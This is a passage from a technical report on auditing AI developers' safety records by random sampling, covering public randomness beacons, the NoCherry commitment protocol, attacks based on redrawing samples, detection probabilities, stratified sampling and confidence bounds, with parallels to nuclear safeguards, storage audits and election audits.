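Either method would suit a quarterly audit of safety records. Dice are easy to understand and need no special technology, but anyone who wasn't in the room has to trust the people who were, or the video. A drand value needs no ceremony, and anybody can check it years later. If the developer published a root every day and the auditor sampled each one separately, rolling dice for each one would be tedious.

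Whichever source of randomness the audit uses, the rules should say in advance which value to use next if the chosen one never appears. Otherwise the developer could wait to see several later values and argue for the one it liked. Such failures do happen. The University of Colorado's quantum beacon, CURBy, produced a value in 99.7% of attempts over its first 40 days, according to Quantum Computing Report. NIST warns that a selected item may also turn out to be unavailable and need a replacement. An audit of safety records should count a missing record as bad and not allow a replacement, since a developer could otherwise claim to have lost any record it didn't want to show.

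### A worked example with missile silos

Arms control has a version of this problem with no auditor. In *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig imagine a state that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. There is no treaty, so foreign inspectors cannot choose silos to check. The state still wants to convince other countries that it is keeping its promise without revealing which silos are empty.

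The state publishes a list of all 300 silos and 200 hashes, each made from the identifier of one empty silo and a random number. Every six months a public random value selects one of the hashes, and the state opens the corresponding silo for satellites to see.

In the study's example, the Universidad de Chile's beacon issues its value at 19:30 UTC on 17 June 2025, the day before the demonstration. The first 32 bits, divided by 200, leave a remainder of 141, and adding one gives entry 142. The next 32 bits give entry 138. The state reveals the silo identifiers and random numbers behind both entries, and anyone can hash them and compare the results with the published list. Drawing two entries instead of one creates a chance of exposing a state that listed the same empty silo twice. The last digit of the beacon's value is even, which selects the lower entry, so the state has to show that silo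 D-96 is empty.

Patton and Podvig want random numbers that are evenly distributed, unknown in advance, and recorded in public where nobody can tamper with them. The national random-number beacons of the United States, Chile and Brazil meet these conditions. They favour the Chilean beacon because it is neutral in most circumstances. Its sources include signals from the country's seismological centre and data from Santiago's public transport. They also accept drand and the EuroMillions lottery, which broadcasts its draws twice a week and has its results kept by each member country. Neutrality could matter for AI developers too, since a Chinese company, or an American one in a dispute with its own government, might object to a beacon run by a US agency.

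One demonstration is a weak test. If the state secretly had 150 missiles deployed, at least 50 of the 200 silos on its list would hold one, and the draw would pick one of those silos one time in four. Four demonstrations over two years would have about a 68% chance of catching the state. Patton and Podvig rely more on how much work cheating would take. A state that emptied those silos before every demonstration and refilled them afterwards would need about 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which others would probably notice.

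A silo's contents can also change after the draw, so the draw takes place only a day before the inspection. Patton and Podvig estimate that removing the warhead section takes at least several hours, and the rest of the missile several more. They conclude that a day is too short to empty a silo, but by their estimates a crew might just manage it. Safety records don't have this problem, because the hash covers the record itself.

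The random numbers in the study's example would need to be longer in practice. They have ten digits, so an outsider would have to try at most 300 silos with ten billion numbers each. One modern graphics card can compute those three trillion hashes in minutes.

### NoCherry

NoCherry, Karamuk and colleagues' sampling protocol for private datasets, is the most complete design for this kind of draw. They built it for private AI benchmarks and list compliance checks among its possible uses.

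The scheme involves four parties. The committer holds the private items and would be the developer in a safety audit. Several independently run servers record when each commitment arrives, without seeing the contents of items that stay closed. The drand beacon supplies the random values. Anyone who has the servers' receipts and the opened items can be a verifier.

Karamuk and colleagues assume that the committer will cheat if it can. It may change its data, register many commitments, run a server of its own, and withhold anything it hasn't published. Individual servers may cheat too. Against this, the protocol relies on five assumptions:

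- Nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or a second input that matches a given hash.
- Nobody can forge the digital signatures.
- Too few of the beacon's operators collude to learn a value early.
- At least one of the servers that the verifier relies on reports arrival times truthfully, with a clock accurate to within a second.
- The function that turns the beacon's value into a selection behaves like a random one.

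The committer hashes every item with a salt, lists the hashes, and signs the list together with the share of items to be opened and the number of the current beacon round. If it signs in round 1,000, the value of round 1,002 determines which items are opened. A server must reject a commitment that arrives less than a second before the scheduled time of round 1,002, and may not use a later round instead.

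The signed round number makes every server use the same beacon value. If each server instead used the next value after the commitment arrived, a commitment that reached one server just before a new value and another just after it would get two different samples, and the committer could show whichever it preferred. Using round 1,002 instead of 1,001 gives the committer two to five seconds to reach every server, depending on when in the round it signed.

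The committer also chooses in advance how the selection works. In batch mode, the protocol opens a fixed number of records, here 200. The program lists all 5,000 record numbers, swaps a randomly chosen one into first place, swaps a random one of the remaining 4,999 into second place, and continues until it has filled 200 places. This makes every possible set of 200 records equally likely, for practical purposes. In per-item mode, each record has an independent 4% chance of being opened, so the total varies, in most quarters between about 170 and 230. Per-item mode suits records that arrive one at a time.

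Batch mode and per-item mode are almost equally likely to select at least one bad record when 25 of 5,000 are bad. They differ when a large part of a small set is bad. If the protocol opens 1% of 100 items and 50 are bad, batch mode selects a bad one half the time, but per-item mode does so only 39.5% of the time, mainly because it often selects nothing. Batch mode suits a quarterly audit better, since the auditor also knows how much work to expect.

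After the draw, each server issues a signed receipt with the commitment, its arrival time, the beacon's value and the list of selected items. The committer then opens those items, and any selected item that stays closed fails the audit. A verifier can check everything offline, even if the servers no longer exist. The committer may also reveal other items, but the protocol labels them separately so that the committer cannot pass off its best records as part of the sample.

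One honest server is enough to stop the developer from backdating a commitment, because the verifier decides beforehand which servers it relies on and requires a receipt from every one. If it requires five receipts and four servers help the developer backdate a commitment made after the draw, the honest fifth refuses and the verifier rejects the bundle. But the verifier has to guess which servers are likely to include an honest one, and it can't tell from a single receipt that a server lied about the time. The arguments for these guarantees are sketches, not full proofs.

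Karamuk and colleagues ran three servers on a local test network with the live drand beacon and staggered the arrival of each commitment by up to three seconds. Without a signed round number, the servers chose different rounds in 211 of 420 trials and made different selections in 208 of those. In 630 trials with the signed number, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions. All 807 used the correct round, and no two accepting servers disagreed.

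Agreement follows from the rule, so these trials mainly show that the software applies the rule properly. Many of the rejections were deliberate, because in 420 trials the committer waited one to six seconds after choosing its round before submitting. But when it submitted at once and relied on a public relay for the current round, the servers still rejected 30% of submissions, because the relay often lagged. Using the committer's own clock as well raised acceptance to 97%. The tests did not measure delays on the wider internet or clock drift.

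As of the November 2026 preprint, NoCherry has not been used in production. Its planned first use is a video benchmark shared between institutions, each with one invited node. NoCherry needs most of its engineering because it completes a draw within seconds. A developer that commits once a quarter could name a beacon round three days ahead, which would give the servers plenty of time to agree. Karamuk and colleagues note that a later round would also give submissions more time to arrive.

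### Redrawing

A public beacon stops the developer from knowing the sample in advance, but the developer can still generate several samples and choose among them, which cryptographers call grinding. For example, it could register five commitments to the same 5,000 records before the random value appears, changing at least one salt each time so that the roots differ. Because the seed includes the root, each commitment gives a different sample. The developer could then publish only the commitment with the cleanest sample. Leaving the root out of the seed wouldn't help, because the developer could put the records in a different order in each commitment.

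Let P be the probability that one honest audit finds at least one bad record. A developer that makes g attempts gets caught only if every sample contains a bad record. The samples are independent, so this happens with probability P^g. With 25 bad records and 200 opened, P is 0.64, by a formula that the next section derives. The probability of getting caught falls to 0.41 after two attempts and about 0.11 after five, so five attempts raise the developer's chance of passing from 36% to 89%.

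| Bad records in 5,000 | Caught with 1 attempt | With 5 attempts | With 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.99997 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |

Redrawing does the most damage when few records are bad. With 250 bad records, the developer would need about 24,500 attempts for an even chance of escaping detection. If the seed were derived from the root, the developer could make those attempts on a laptop. With a beacon, it would have to register each commitment in public before the draw, and somebody would notice 24,500 of them. With fewer bad records, the developer would need fewer attempts, and five commitments might go unnoticed.

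NoCherry counters this by giving each commitment a name, which consists of the developer's signing key, a label such as "safety records", and a number for the period. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name. If the verifier requires receipts from all its chosen servers for one agreed name, and at least one of those servers is honest, the developer can get a full set of receipts for only one commitment.

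The developer could also register under the agreed name, see the sample, and abandon the audit if the sample is bad. It might then claim that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under another name. The high rejection rates in the experiments make that excuse believable. After the draw, the verifier therefore asks every server which commitment it holds under the agreed name, rather than relying on the developer's account. If any server holds one with the developer's signature, the audit uses that commitment, and it fails if the developer cannot produce a complete set of receipts and openings for it. The verifier allows a new name only if every server answers and none lists the old one. Servers cannot falsely attribute a commitment to an honest developer, because the verifier ignores entries without the developer's signature.

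This is strict, because an honest developer can fail the audit if one server breaks down after others have accepted the commitment. That would happen too often if the window were only a few seconds. This is another reason to leave days between the commitment and the draw, so that the developer can resend the same commitment to a server that was down.

Names only work if the developer cannot invent new ones. Signing keys are free to create, so a company could register the same files under ten keys and present the one with the most favorable sample as its official key. NoCherry leaves it to whoever runs the audit to prevent this, and its planned deployment gives each institution a single accountable identity. NoCherry also has no public log of all registrations, so a server could leave entries out of its list undetected.

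Frontier developers are easier to hold to a single commitment than anonymous users of a protocol, because there are few of them and a regulator or auditor can state before each quarter which key each developer must use, where it must publish its root, and by what date. If a developer publishes two roots in the same official gazette, everyone can see both. The rules could allow it to correct a mistake before the draw, provided that only the last root published before the deadline counts. A developer that withdraws its commitment after the draw, or misses the deadline, should fail the audit for that quarter.

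## The probability that a sample contains a bad record

Once the developer has published its root and a beacon has picked the sample, the chance that the sample contains a bad record depends on the number of committed records (n), the number of those that are bad (k), and the number the auditor opens (m). In the running example, n is 5,000 and m is 200. The auditor doesn't know k, so it is useful to calculate this chance for each possible value of k.

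### Counting the possible samples

Suppose a developer has ten records, two of them bad, and the auditor opens three. There are 120 ways to choose three records from ten, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight good ones. If all 120 choices are equally likely, the audit misses both bad records with probability 56/120, or about 0.47, and finds at least one with probability about 0.53.

The same count works for any numbers. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m records from n. The detection probability is then

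P = 1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m).

Statisticians call the distribution behind this formula hypergeometric. It describes draws without replacement, in which the auditor never opens the same record twice.

An auditor can also calculate the chance of a miss by going through the bad records one at a time, instead of the opened ones. In the small example, seven of the ten records stay closed. The first bad record is among those seven with probability 7/10, and if it is, the second is among the other six with probability 6/9. The chance that both stay closed is the product, again 0.47. For 25 bad records among 5,000, the auditor can use a spreadsheet to multiply 25 fractions, starting with 4,800/5,000 and 4,799/4,999.

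A shortcut replaces all of these fractions with the first one:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

With 4% of the records opened, the chance of missing all k bad records is about 0.96^k. The later fractions in the exact product are slightly smaller than the first, so this approximation overstates the chance of a miss, and an auditor who relies on it errs on the safe side. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) use this inequality in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* to decide how many used reactor fuel assemblies an inspector should check.

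### What a sample of 200 finds

| Bad records among 5,000 | Share of the set | P, exact | P, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.1847 | 0.1846 |
| 25 | 0.5% | 0.6405 | 0.6396 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.8714 | 0.8701 |
| 250 | 5% | 0.99997 | 0.99996 |

If the developer approved one release without the required evaluation and followed every other rule, there is a 96% chance that the audit will not open the record of that approval. If one record in twenty is bad, a sample of 200 will miss all the bad records in only about one audit in 35,000. The audit is therefore good at finding repeated violations but poor at finding a single one, and improving the cryptography would not change that.

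P is the chance of finding at least one bad record, but the audit will usually find few. With 25 bad records in the set, the sample will contain one on average. The chance of finding none is 0.36, of finding exactly one 0.38, and of finding two or more 0.26. An audit that finds any bad records will therefore often find only one, which the developer can call a slip.

Tadi and colleagues checked the formula by simulation on their stored files. They altered 10 of 1,000 files and drew 10,000 samples of 100 files each. The samples included an altered file 65.1% of the time, compared with the calculated 65.3%, and every other combination they tried came within half a percentage point of the calculated value. This agreement was expected because the formula is a theorem, but it confirms that their program draws samples properly.

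The shortcut fails when bad records make up a large part of the set. If the developer's 100 release approvals are treated as a separate set, with 50 of them bad and four opened, the sampling rate is still 4% and k is still 50, so the shortcut still gives 0.87. The exact figure is 0.94, because each good approval the auditor opens leaves a higher proportion of bad ones among the rest. If only 60 of the 100 approvals are good, an auditor who opens 61 is certain to find a bad one, but the shortcut gives slightly less than 1.

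In NoCherry's per-item mode, which selects each record independently, the shortcut is exact.

### How many records to open

An auditor planning an audit usually starts from the other end, with a number of bad records that the audit ought to catch and a chance of missing them that everyone can accept. Call that chance β. Setting (1 − m/n)^k equal to β and solving for m gives

m ≈ n × (1 − β^(1/k)),

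rounded up to a whole record. For 25 bad records and a 5% chance of a miss, 0.05^(1/25) is 0.887, and 5,000 × 0.113 comes to 565 records. That is nearly three times the 200 the auditor has time for.

| Bad records the audit should catch | Records to open for P = 0.95 | Records to open for P = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 | 4,950 |
| 5 | 2,254 | 3,010 |
| 25 | 565 | 842 |
| 50 | 291 | 440 |
| 250 | 60 | 92 |

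This formula has a long history in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian plants into weapons. A plant's operator declares what it holds, and inspectors verify a random sample of the declared items. An IAEA technical manual on inspection statistics (1982) derives the formula from the same hypergeometric count, where k is the amount of material a diverter would want divided by the amount in one item. In one worked example, there are 360 containers, each with 0.375 kilograms of plutonium, and a diverter wants 8 kilograms, or the contents of about 21 containers. By the formula, the inspector needs to check 48 containers for a 95% chance of finding at least one that has been emptied.

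The manual assumes that a diverter will completely empty each container they tamper with, since tampering with fewer items gives the inspector fewer chances to find one. It also counts a single defective item as detection, which keeps the sample as small as possible, and treats the response to a detection separately.

The formula slightly overestimates the sample size because it comes from the shortcut. The manual has a closer version, m ≈ ½ × (1 − β^(1/k)) × (2n − k + 1), which gives 564 records instead of 565 in the example above. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) reports that an exact calculation reduces the sample by zero to three items in every case relevant to safeguards. That difference could matter when each inspection takes an hour of work in a radioactive area, but an auditor of safety records can ignore it.

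The choice of k is much harder to carry over. The agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, so a diverter who takes less gains little. Safety records have no such threshold, and a developer that wants to release a model before its tests are finished needs only one bad approval. The auditor has to decide how much misconduct the audit should be able to find, and should write that down before the draw. Otherwise, the developer and auditor could agree afterwards that the sample was big enough.

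The safeguards formula also assumes that all items in a group contain the same mass of material before any diversion (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*). Safety records vary far more than fuel containers do, but a simple random draw gives a release approval the same 4% chance of selection as a routine test log.

### Why the size of the archive hardly matters

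An auditor who cares about the proportion of bad records does not need a sample ten times as large for an archive ten times as large. If 1% of the records are bad, each record the auditor opens is good with probability 0.99, and 460 in a row are good with probability 0.99^460, or 0.0098. This calculation does not use the size of the archive, which matters only because the auditor never opens the same record twice. That makes the chance of finding no bad records slightly lower than 0.0098.

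Cloud storage researchers have used this fact since 2007. A customer who uploads a file and deletes the local copy cannot easily tell whether the storage company still has all of it. The company may hide an accidental loss, or delete data that nobody reads so it can resell the space. Downloading the whole file to check would be slow and expensive. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposed a test in which the customer asks about a random set of the file's blocks. Before uploading, the customer computes a short tag for each block. The server must combine the requested blocks and their tags into one small proof, which it cannot do without the blocks.

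*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the work by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 1% of them corrupted by the server. A challenge to 460 random blocks detects the damage with a probability of 99.1%. With sampling, their program checked a 64-megabyte file in about 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for reading all of it. The saving grows with the size of the file, because the number of blocks in a challenge stays the same.

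The next table gives the smallest sample that has a 99% chance of including a bad record when 1% of the set is bad.

| Records in the set | Bad records | Records to open | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 368 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 438 | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 448 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 458 | 0.46% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 459 | 0.046% |

The IAEA manual contains a similar comparison. A diverter would have to falsify 75 items in a group of 12,000, or 300 items in a group of 47,760, which is about 0.6% in each case. For a 95% chance of detection, an inspector checks 470 items in the smaller group and 475 in the larger one.

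As a rule of thumb for large sets, the sample size should be about 3 divided by the fraction of bad records for a 95% chance of catching at least one, and about 4.6 divided by that fraction for a 99% chance. If 1% of records are bad, that means sampling about 300 or 460 records, and if 0.1% are bad, about 3,000 or 4,600.

These results assume a fixed proportion of bad records. If the number of bad records stays fixed while the archive grows, a sample of 200 becomes less likely to contain one. With 25 bad records, P is 0.64 in a set of 5,000 but only 0.40 in a set of 10,000. Opening a fixed share of the records, NoCherry's method for countering padding, keeps P nearly constant. Karamuk and colleagues report that when 10% of a set with ten bad items is opened, P is 0.670 for 100 items, 0.653 for 1,000 and 0.651 for 10,000.

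With a fixed sample size, more misconduct can also go undetected as a company grows. If a developer keeps a million records and 1,000 are bad, a sample of 459 would miss all the bad ones 63% of the time, because they are only 0.1% of the set. That may be acceptable if the bad records are badly formatted test logs, which do little harm, but not if they are unauthorised exceptions.

Storage systems can make up for the small losses that random sampling misses, but the same method does not help auditors find bad safety records. Ateniese and colleagues note that spot checks will not detect a single corrupted block, so they have the customer encode the file with redundant blocks before uploading it. The customer can then rebuild any small part that goes missing. To destroy data beyond repair, the server would have to corrupt many blocks, which a spot check would probably detect. With reasonable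 settings, this reduces the chance of a successful attack from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. A developer could use the same encoding to protect its records from accidental loss. But redundancy only restores what a record originally contained, so it would not help if staff had approved a release without the tests.

### When the reviewer overlooks a bad record

So far P has been the chance that a bad record lands in the sample. In a storage audit this is also the chance of detection, because a computer compares hashes and the hash of any altered block won't match. An auditor of safety records has to read them and may not notice what is wrong.

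Suppose the auditor recognises a bad record 80% of the time. For a given bad record, the chance of being both drawn and recognised is 0.04 × 0.8, or 0.032. With 25 bad records, the chance that the audit finds none is about 0.968^25, or 0.44, so P falls from 0.64 to 0.56. With 50 bad records it falls from 0.87 to 0.80, and with 250 it stays above 0.999. The effect is the same as a perfect reviewer opening 160 records instead of 200, and the auditor could offset it by opening 250.

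That calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent, which they might be if the reviewer were tired or in a hurry, but often won't be. If all 25 bad records come from one team that altered its scores in the same plausible way, the reviewer will probably recognise all of them or none. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the reviewer can recognise the alteration. Then P is 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.51, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 0.8, however many bad records there are. Only a different method of checking, such as rerunning a test, would help with the other 20%.

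Someone diverting nuclear material can take a little from many items or a lot from a few. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond of 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each made of 96 pins and containing about 2 kilograms of plutonium. To get 8 kilograms, a diverter could take one pin from each of 384 assemblies or every pin from four. The first method leaves 384 altered assemblies to find, but an inspector who checks one can barely tell that anything is missing. The second leaves only four, though the loss is obvious if the inspector looks at any of them.

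Inspectors can use three instruments. A simple viewing device takes about three seconds per assembly but detects missing pins only if all of them are gone. A digital version takes a minute and detects a loss of at least 30%. A tomography system, which scans the assembly for gamma rays, takes seven minutes and can detect one missing pin. Krieger and colleagues calculate that, to have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion however it is carried out, the inspector needs to check 379 assemblies with the tomography system, 543 others with the digital viewer and another 172 with the simple one. The measurements would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours.

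An auditor of safety records could divide up the work in the same way. Checking a record's signature and date takes a minute, while comparing a reported score with the test's raw output may take half a day. The auditor might check signatures and dates on all 200 records but trace only 40 of them, also chosen at random, back to the raw output. If 25 records have missing signatures, the chance of finding at least one is still 0.64. If 25 have carefully forged scores, the chance is only 0.18, because only 40 records get the check that could expose them. An audit report that says "200 records reviewed" would hide this difference, so the auditor should report how many records received each kind of check.

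### Repeated audits

A developer that publishes a root every quarter faces a new draw every quarter. If it has the same number of bad records each time and the draws are independent, the chance that every audit misses them is the chance that one audit does, raised to the power of the number of audits.

| Bad records in every quarter | P after 1 audit | After 4 audits | After 8 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
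| 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

A developer that routinely breaks its rules is therefore much less likely to pass a year of audits than a single audit. But a developer with only one bad record per quarter would have a better than even chance of passing every audit for four years. Its chance of having been caught would first exceed one half after the seventeenth quarter.

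The probability of detection accumulates across quarterly audits only if violations recur. Suppose staff rushed out one model in the spring, leaving 25 bad records, and kept every rule afterwards. The spring audit finds at least one of them with probability 0.64. The summer, autumn and winter audits draw from their own committed sets, which contain none of the 25, so the probability is still 0.64 at the end of the year. The auditor could raise it to 0.87 by drawing a second sample of 200 from the spring records with a fresh random value, provided the developer has kept the old records and salts and the rules allow the auditor to sample them again.

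Storage audits have an advantage here. The scheme of Ateniese and colleagues allows unlimited challenges, and a lost block stays lost, so each new challenge to the same file is another chance to find it.

A developer also gains nothing by spreading a fixed number of violations over the year. If all 25 violations fall in one quarter, the chance of escaping detection is about 0.96^25. If 10 fall in one quarter and 5 in each of the others, the chance is about 0.96^10 × 0.96^5 × 0.96^5 × 0.96^5, which is also 0.96^25. The IAEA manual proves the equivalent result for diverters who take material from several parts of a plant. It works through three ways of splitting a diversion of 1,500 kilograms of uranium among seven groups of items. The sample from each group is large enough to catch the whole amount if it were missing there. The diverter would escape with probability 0.044, 0.049 or 0.043,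 all below the 0.05 the inspectors had planned for.

Repeating an audit does not help detect a fault that the reviewer cannot recognise. If a reviewer always accepts a certain kind of forgery, eight audits by that reviewer are no more likely to detect it than one.

### Why the draw has to be random

A large sample is no protection if the developer can predict which records it will include. Suppose the auditor always opens the most recent 2,000 of each quarter's 5,000 records. A developer that knows this can keep its 25 bad records among the older 3,000, and the audit will never find one. A random sample of only 200 records would include at least one of them 64% of the time.

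Honest mistakes tend to cluster, for example in the week before a launch, and an auditor who picked records by date could easily miss that week. If errors were scattered through the files with no pattern, the method of selection might matter less, because any 200 records would be about as likely to include one as any other 200. Deliberate violations are wherever the developer chose to put them. With a random draw, the formula holds for every possible arrangement of bad records, so the auditor doesn't have to guess how they got there.

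The chance of finding a bad record depends on how the sample is drawn, even when every record is equally likely to be selected. If the auditor uses the beacon to pick a random starting point between 1 and 25 and then opens every 25th record, the sample contains 200 records and each record has a 4% chance of selection. But there are only 25 possible samples. The developer decides the order of the records in the tree, so it could place its 25 bad records exactly 25 apart, at positions 7, 32, 57 and so on. They would then all be in the same sample, and the chance of detecting any of them would be 4%, the same as for a single bad record.

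The formula assumes that every possible set of 200 records is equally likely to be drawn, as in NoCherry's batch mode, and that the developer cannot redraw. Under those conditions, the sample has the same 64% chance of including at least one of 25 bad records wherever the developer puts them.

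## Sampling high-stakes records more heavily and reading the result

Giving every record the same 4% chance of being sampled works well for rules that staff apply hundreds of times a quarter. If they often log tests late, some late logs will probably turn up in the sample, and the auditor doesn't need to see all of them to detect the problem. But if a model fails its biological-weapons evaluation and an executive signs the release anyway, the audit has a 96% chance of missing that approval.

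### Opening every approval

The auditor can instead divide the records into classes, called strata, and sample each class at its own rate. In the running example, the auditor could use 100 of the 200 openings on the 100 release approvals and the other 100 on a random sample of the remaining 4,900 records.

| Approvals opened | Other records opened | Chance of finding one bad approval | Chance of finding any of 25 bad records among the others |
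|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 (plain draw) | About 196 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The last figure comes from the formula in the previous section, with 100 openings among 4,900 records. Opening every approval reduces the auditor's chance of catching a moderate problem elsewhere by about a third. To get back to 0.64, the auditor would have to open about 196 of the other records, or nearly 300 including the approvals.

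Financial auditors make the same tradeoff. The PCAOB oversees auditors of US listed companies, and its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, tells them to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting the risk of a sample, such as one that could by itself be misstated by more than the auditor can tolerate. The closest equivalent in a safety file is an approval that overrides a failed test. The auditor removes such items from the pool and samples the rest, perhaps in groups of similar items. The standard also says that every item in the pool should have an opportunity to be selected, so an auditor short of time shouldn't drop the test logs altogether. A developer would put anything it wanted to hide in a class of records that nobody ever opens.

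The auditor can split the other 4,900 records further. Suppose 4,000 of them are evaluation runs and 900 are risk assessments, exceptions and incident reports, which tend to matter more. If the auditor opens 60 of the 900 and 40 of the 4,000, its chance of seeing any given exception rises from 2% to 6.7%, but its chance of finding at least one of 25 bad evaluation runs drops to 22%.

Some financial auditors sample transactions with probability proportional to their value. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on simulated accounts whose large transactions were ten to a thousand times the size of the small ones. The goal was to estimate the misstated share of the money with a 95% confidence interval five percentage points wide. Sampling by value took far fewer transactions than sampling with equal probability,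 which in its basic form ended up examining every transaction. The paper also shows how to use an AI system's suspicion scores to guide the sampling, or to include them in the calculation afterwards so that the estimate stays valid even if the scores are worthless.

Safety records have no dollar values to weight by, and suspicion scores are harder to use because the auditor can't run a scoring program on records it hasn't seen. If the developer ran the program, it could keep rewriting a bad record until it scored low, then commit it. Weighting by a few classes defined in the rules is cruder but leaves less room for this.

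### Fixing the classes, and misfiled records

The class has to be one of the hashed fields in each record, so that moving a record to another class after the draw would change the root. The developer can also sort the records by class before building the tree, so that approvals take positions 1 to 100 and everything else takes 101 to 5,000. It can then state the size of each class in the signed statement that carries the root. The drawing program turns the beacon's value into 100 different numbers between 101 and 5,000.

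Election officials fix their strata and batches in much the same way. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each batch holds and where it is stored. They advise auditors to check the manifest's total against the election results and to count the ballots in every batch they open, because an inaccurate manifest can invalidate the statistics. Georgia went further in its audit of a June 2026 primary runoff. According to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), an official tweeted the SHA-256 hash of a file containing the machine counts for every batch in the state, so anyone could later confirm that the published counts were the ones the audit had started with.

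A developer can't change a record's label undetected after committing to it, but the label may have been wrong from the start. If a developer files a release approval as a "risk assessment note", the chance that the auditor opens it falls from 100% to about 2%. Several rules make such mislabeling harder.

The rules should define an approval as any record that permits staff or customers to use a model, whatever its title. An auditor can then recognise a misfiled approval on sight and should count it as a breach even if the release itself was in order. This helps against repeated misfiling, since the audit would catch at least one of 25 misfiled approvals with probability 0.40, but it does little against a single one.

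To find misclassified or missing approvals, the auditor needs a separate record to compare them with. The PCAOB standard notes that sampling the recorded items in an account cannot reveal items left out of it. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor samples shipping documents instead. Here the auditor has all 100 approvals open and can compare them with a list of the models customers used during the quarter. If a model on the list has no approval in the class, its approval is in the wrong class or doesn't exist.

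Links from other records can also expose a misfiled approval. Suppose the rules require every evaluation run or incident report on a released model to contain the hash of the approval that released it. If 50 of the 4,900 other records cite the misfiled approval, the auditor's 100 openings will include at least one of them about 64% of the time. The auditor can then follow the link, find that the approval is not among the 100 records filed as high-stakes, and ask why.

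A developer could also overfill the heavily sampled class. If the rule were "200 openings, approvals first", 200 trivial approvals would use up the whole audit and leave the other records unchecked. The rule should therefore be "all approvals, plus 100 others", so that padding gives the auditor more work but doesn't reduce the number of other records opened.

Auditors may want to see particular records, such as the incident report on an outage that made the news. Election auditors also choose some batches deliberately, and *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) refers to a method for adding these batches without invalidating the statistics. The simplest way for a safety auditor to do the same is to report the chosen records separately and calculate bounds from only the random ones.

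### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the auditor makes a plain draw of 200 records and finds nothing wrong. The auditor would usually then work out how many bad records the set could contain before a clean sample became implausible. If a proportion p of a large set is bad, the probability of drawing 200 good records is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 0.05 when p is about 1.5%. The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1.5% of the records are bad, which is 75 of the 5,000. The exact calculation for a set this size gives 72.

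The auditor can look up the same bound for samples that do contain failures. The figures below are from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces a table from the American accountants' guide to sampling. The table assumes a large population, so it slightly overstates the bounds here.

| Bad records found | Upper bound, 200 drawn from all 5,000 | Upper bound, 100 drawn from the other 4,900 |
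|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% (75 records) | 3.0% (147) |
| 1 | 2.4% (120) | 4.7% (230) |
| 2 | 3.2% (160) | 6.2% (304) |
| 3 | 3.9% (195) | 7.6% (372) |

In the audit that opened this report, the auditor found two bad records among 200. The best single estimate is that 1% of the set, or 50 records, is bad, but the sample is compatible with up to about 160 bad records.

The 95% means that if the developer had 75 bad records, about 95 audits in 100 would find at least one of them. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the developer has fewer than 75, because the number of bad records is fixed and only the draw is random.

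Sampling therefore cannot rule out a single bad record, however serious. An auditor who samples 200 records will find no bad ones if the developer has none, but will also find none 96% of the time if the developer has exactly one.

If the auditor instead reads all 100 approvals and finds no failures, it can say that none of them is bad, subject only to its ability to recognise a bad one. If it also opens a random 100 of the other 4,900 records and finds no failures, it can say only that at most about 3% of those 4,900 are bad. Combining the two results and reporting "200 records opened, no failures, at most 1.5% bad" would be wrong, because reading the approvals gives no information about the other 4,900.

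If the auditor gives 95% bounds for two separately sampled classes, the chance that at least one of them is wrong can reach nearly 10%. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) controls the combined risk by setting a stricter limit for each group of counties. A 4% risk in one group and a 1.04% risk in the other combine to just under 5%. A class that the auditor opens in full has no sampling risk, so it adds nothing to the total.

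How many bad records an auditor can tolerate is a separate question from how many there might be. In the PCAOB standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, which a sample of 60 supports if it contains no failures but not if it contains two. In the running example, 5% would be 250 records. Financial auditors can accept that rate for a single internal control because they have other evidence and because a lapse in a control often does no damage. For example, a payment without a signature on file may still have been properly authorised. An unsigned test log may be similarly harmless, but nobody would accept a tolerable rate of 5% for releases approved despite failed tests.

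Under the standard, auditors should also consider the cause of each failure, and fraud ordinarily calls for a broader response than error. One bad record in 200 gives an upper bound of 2.4% whether somebody typed the wrong date or rewrote a score. The rewritten score should worry the auditor much more, because whoever rewrote it may have rewritten others, and more skilfully.

### Why opening more records needs its own rule

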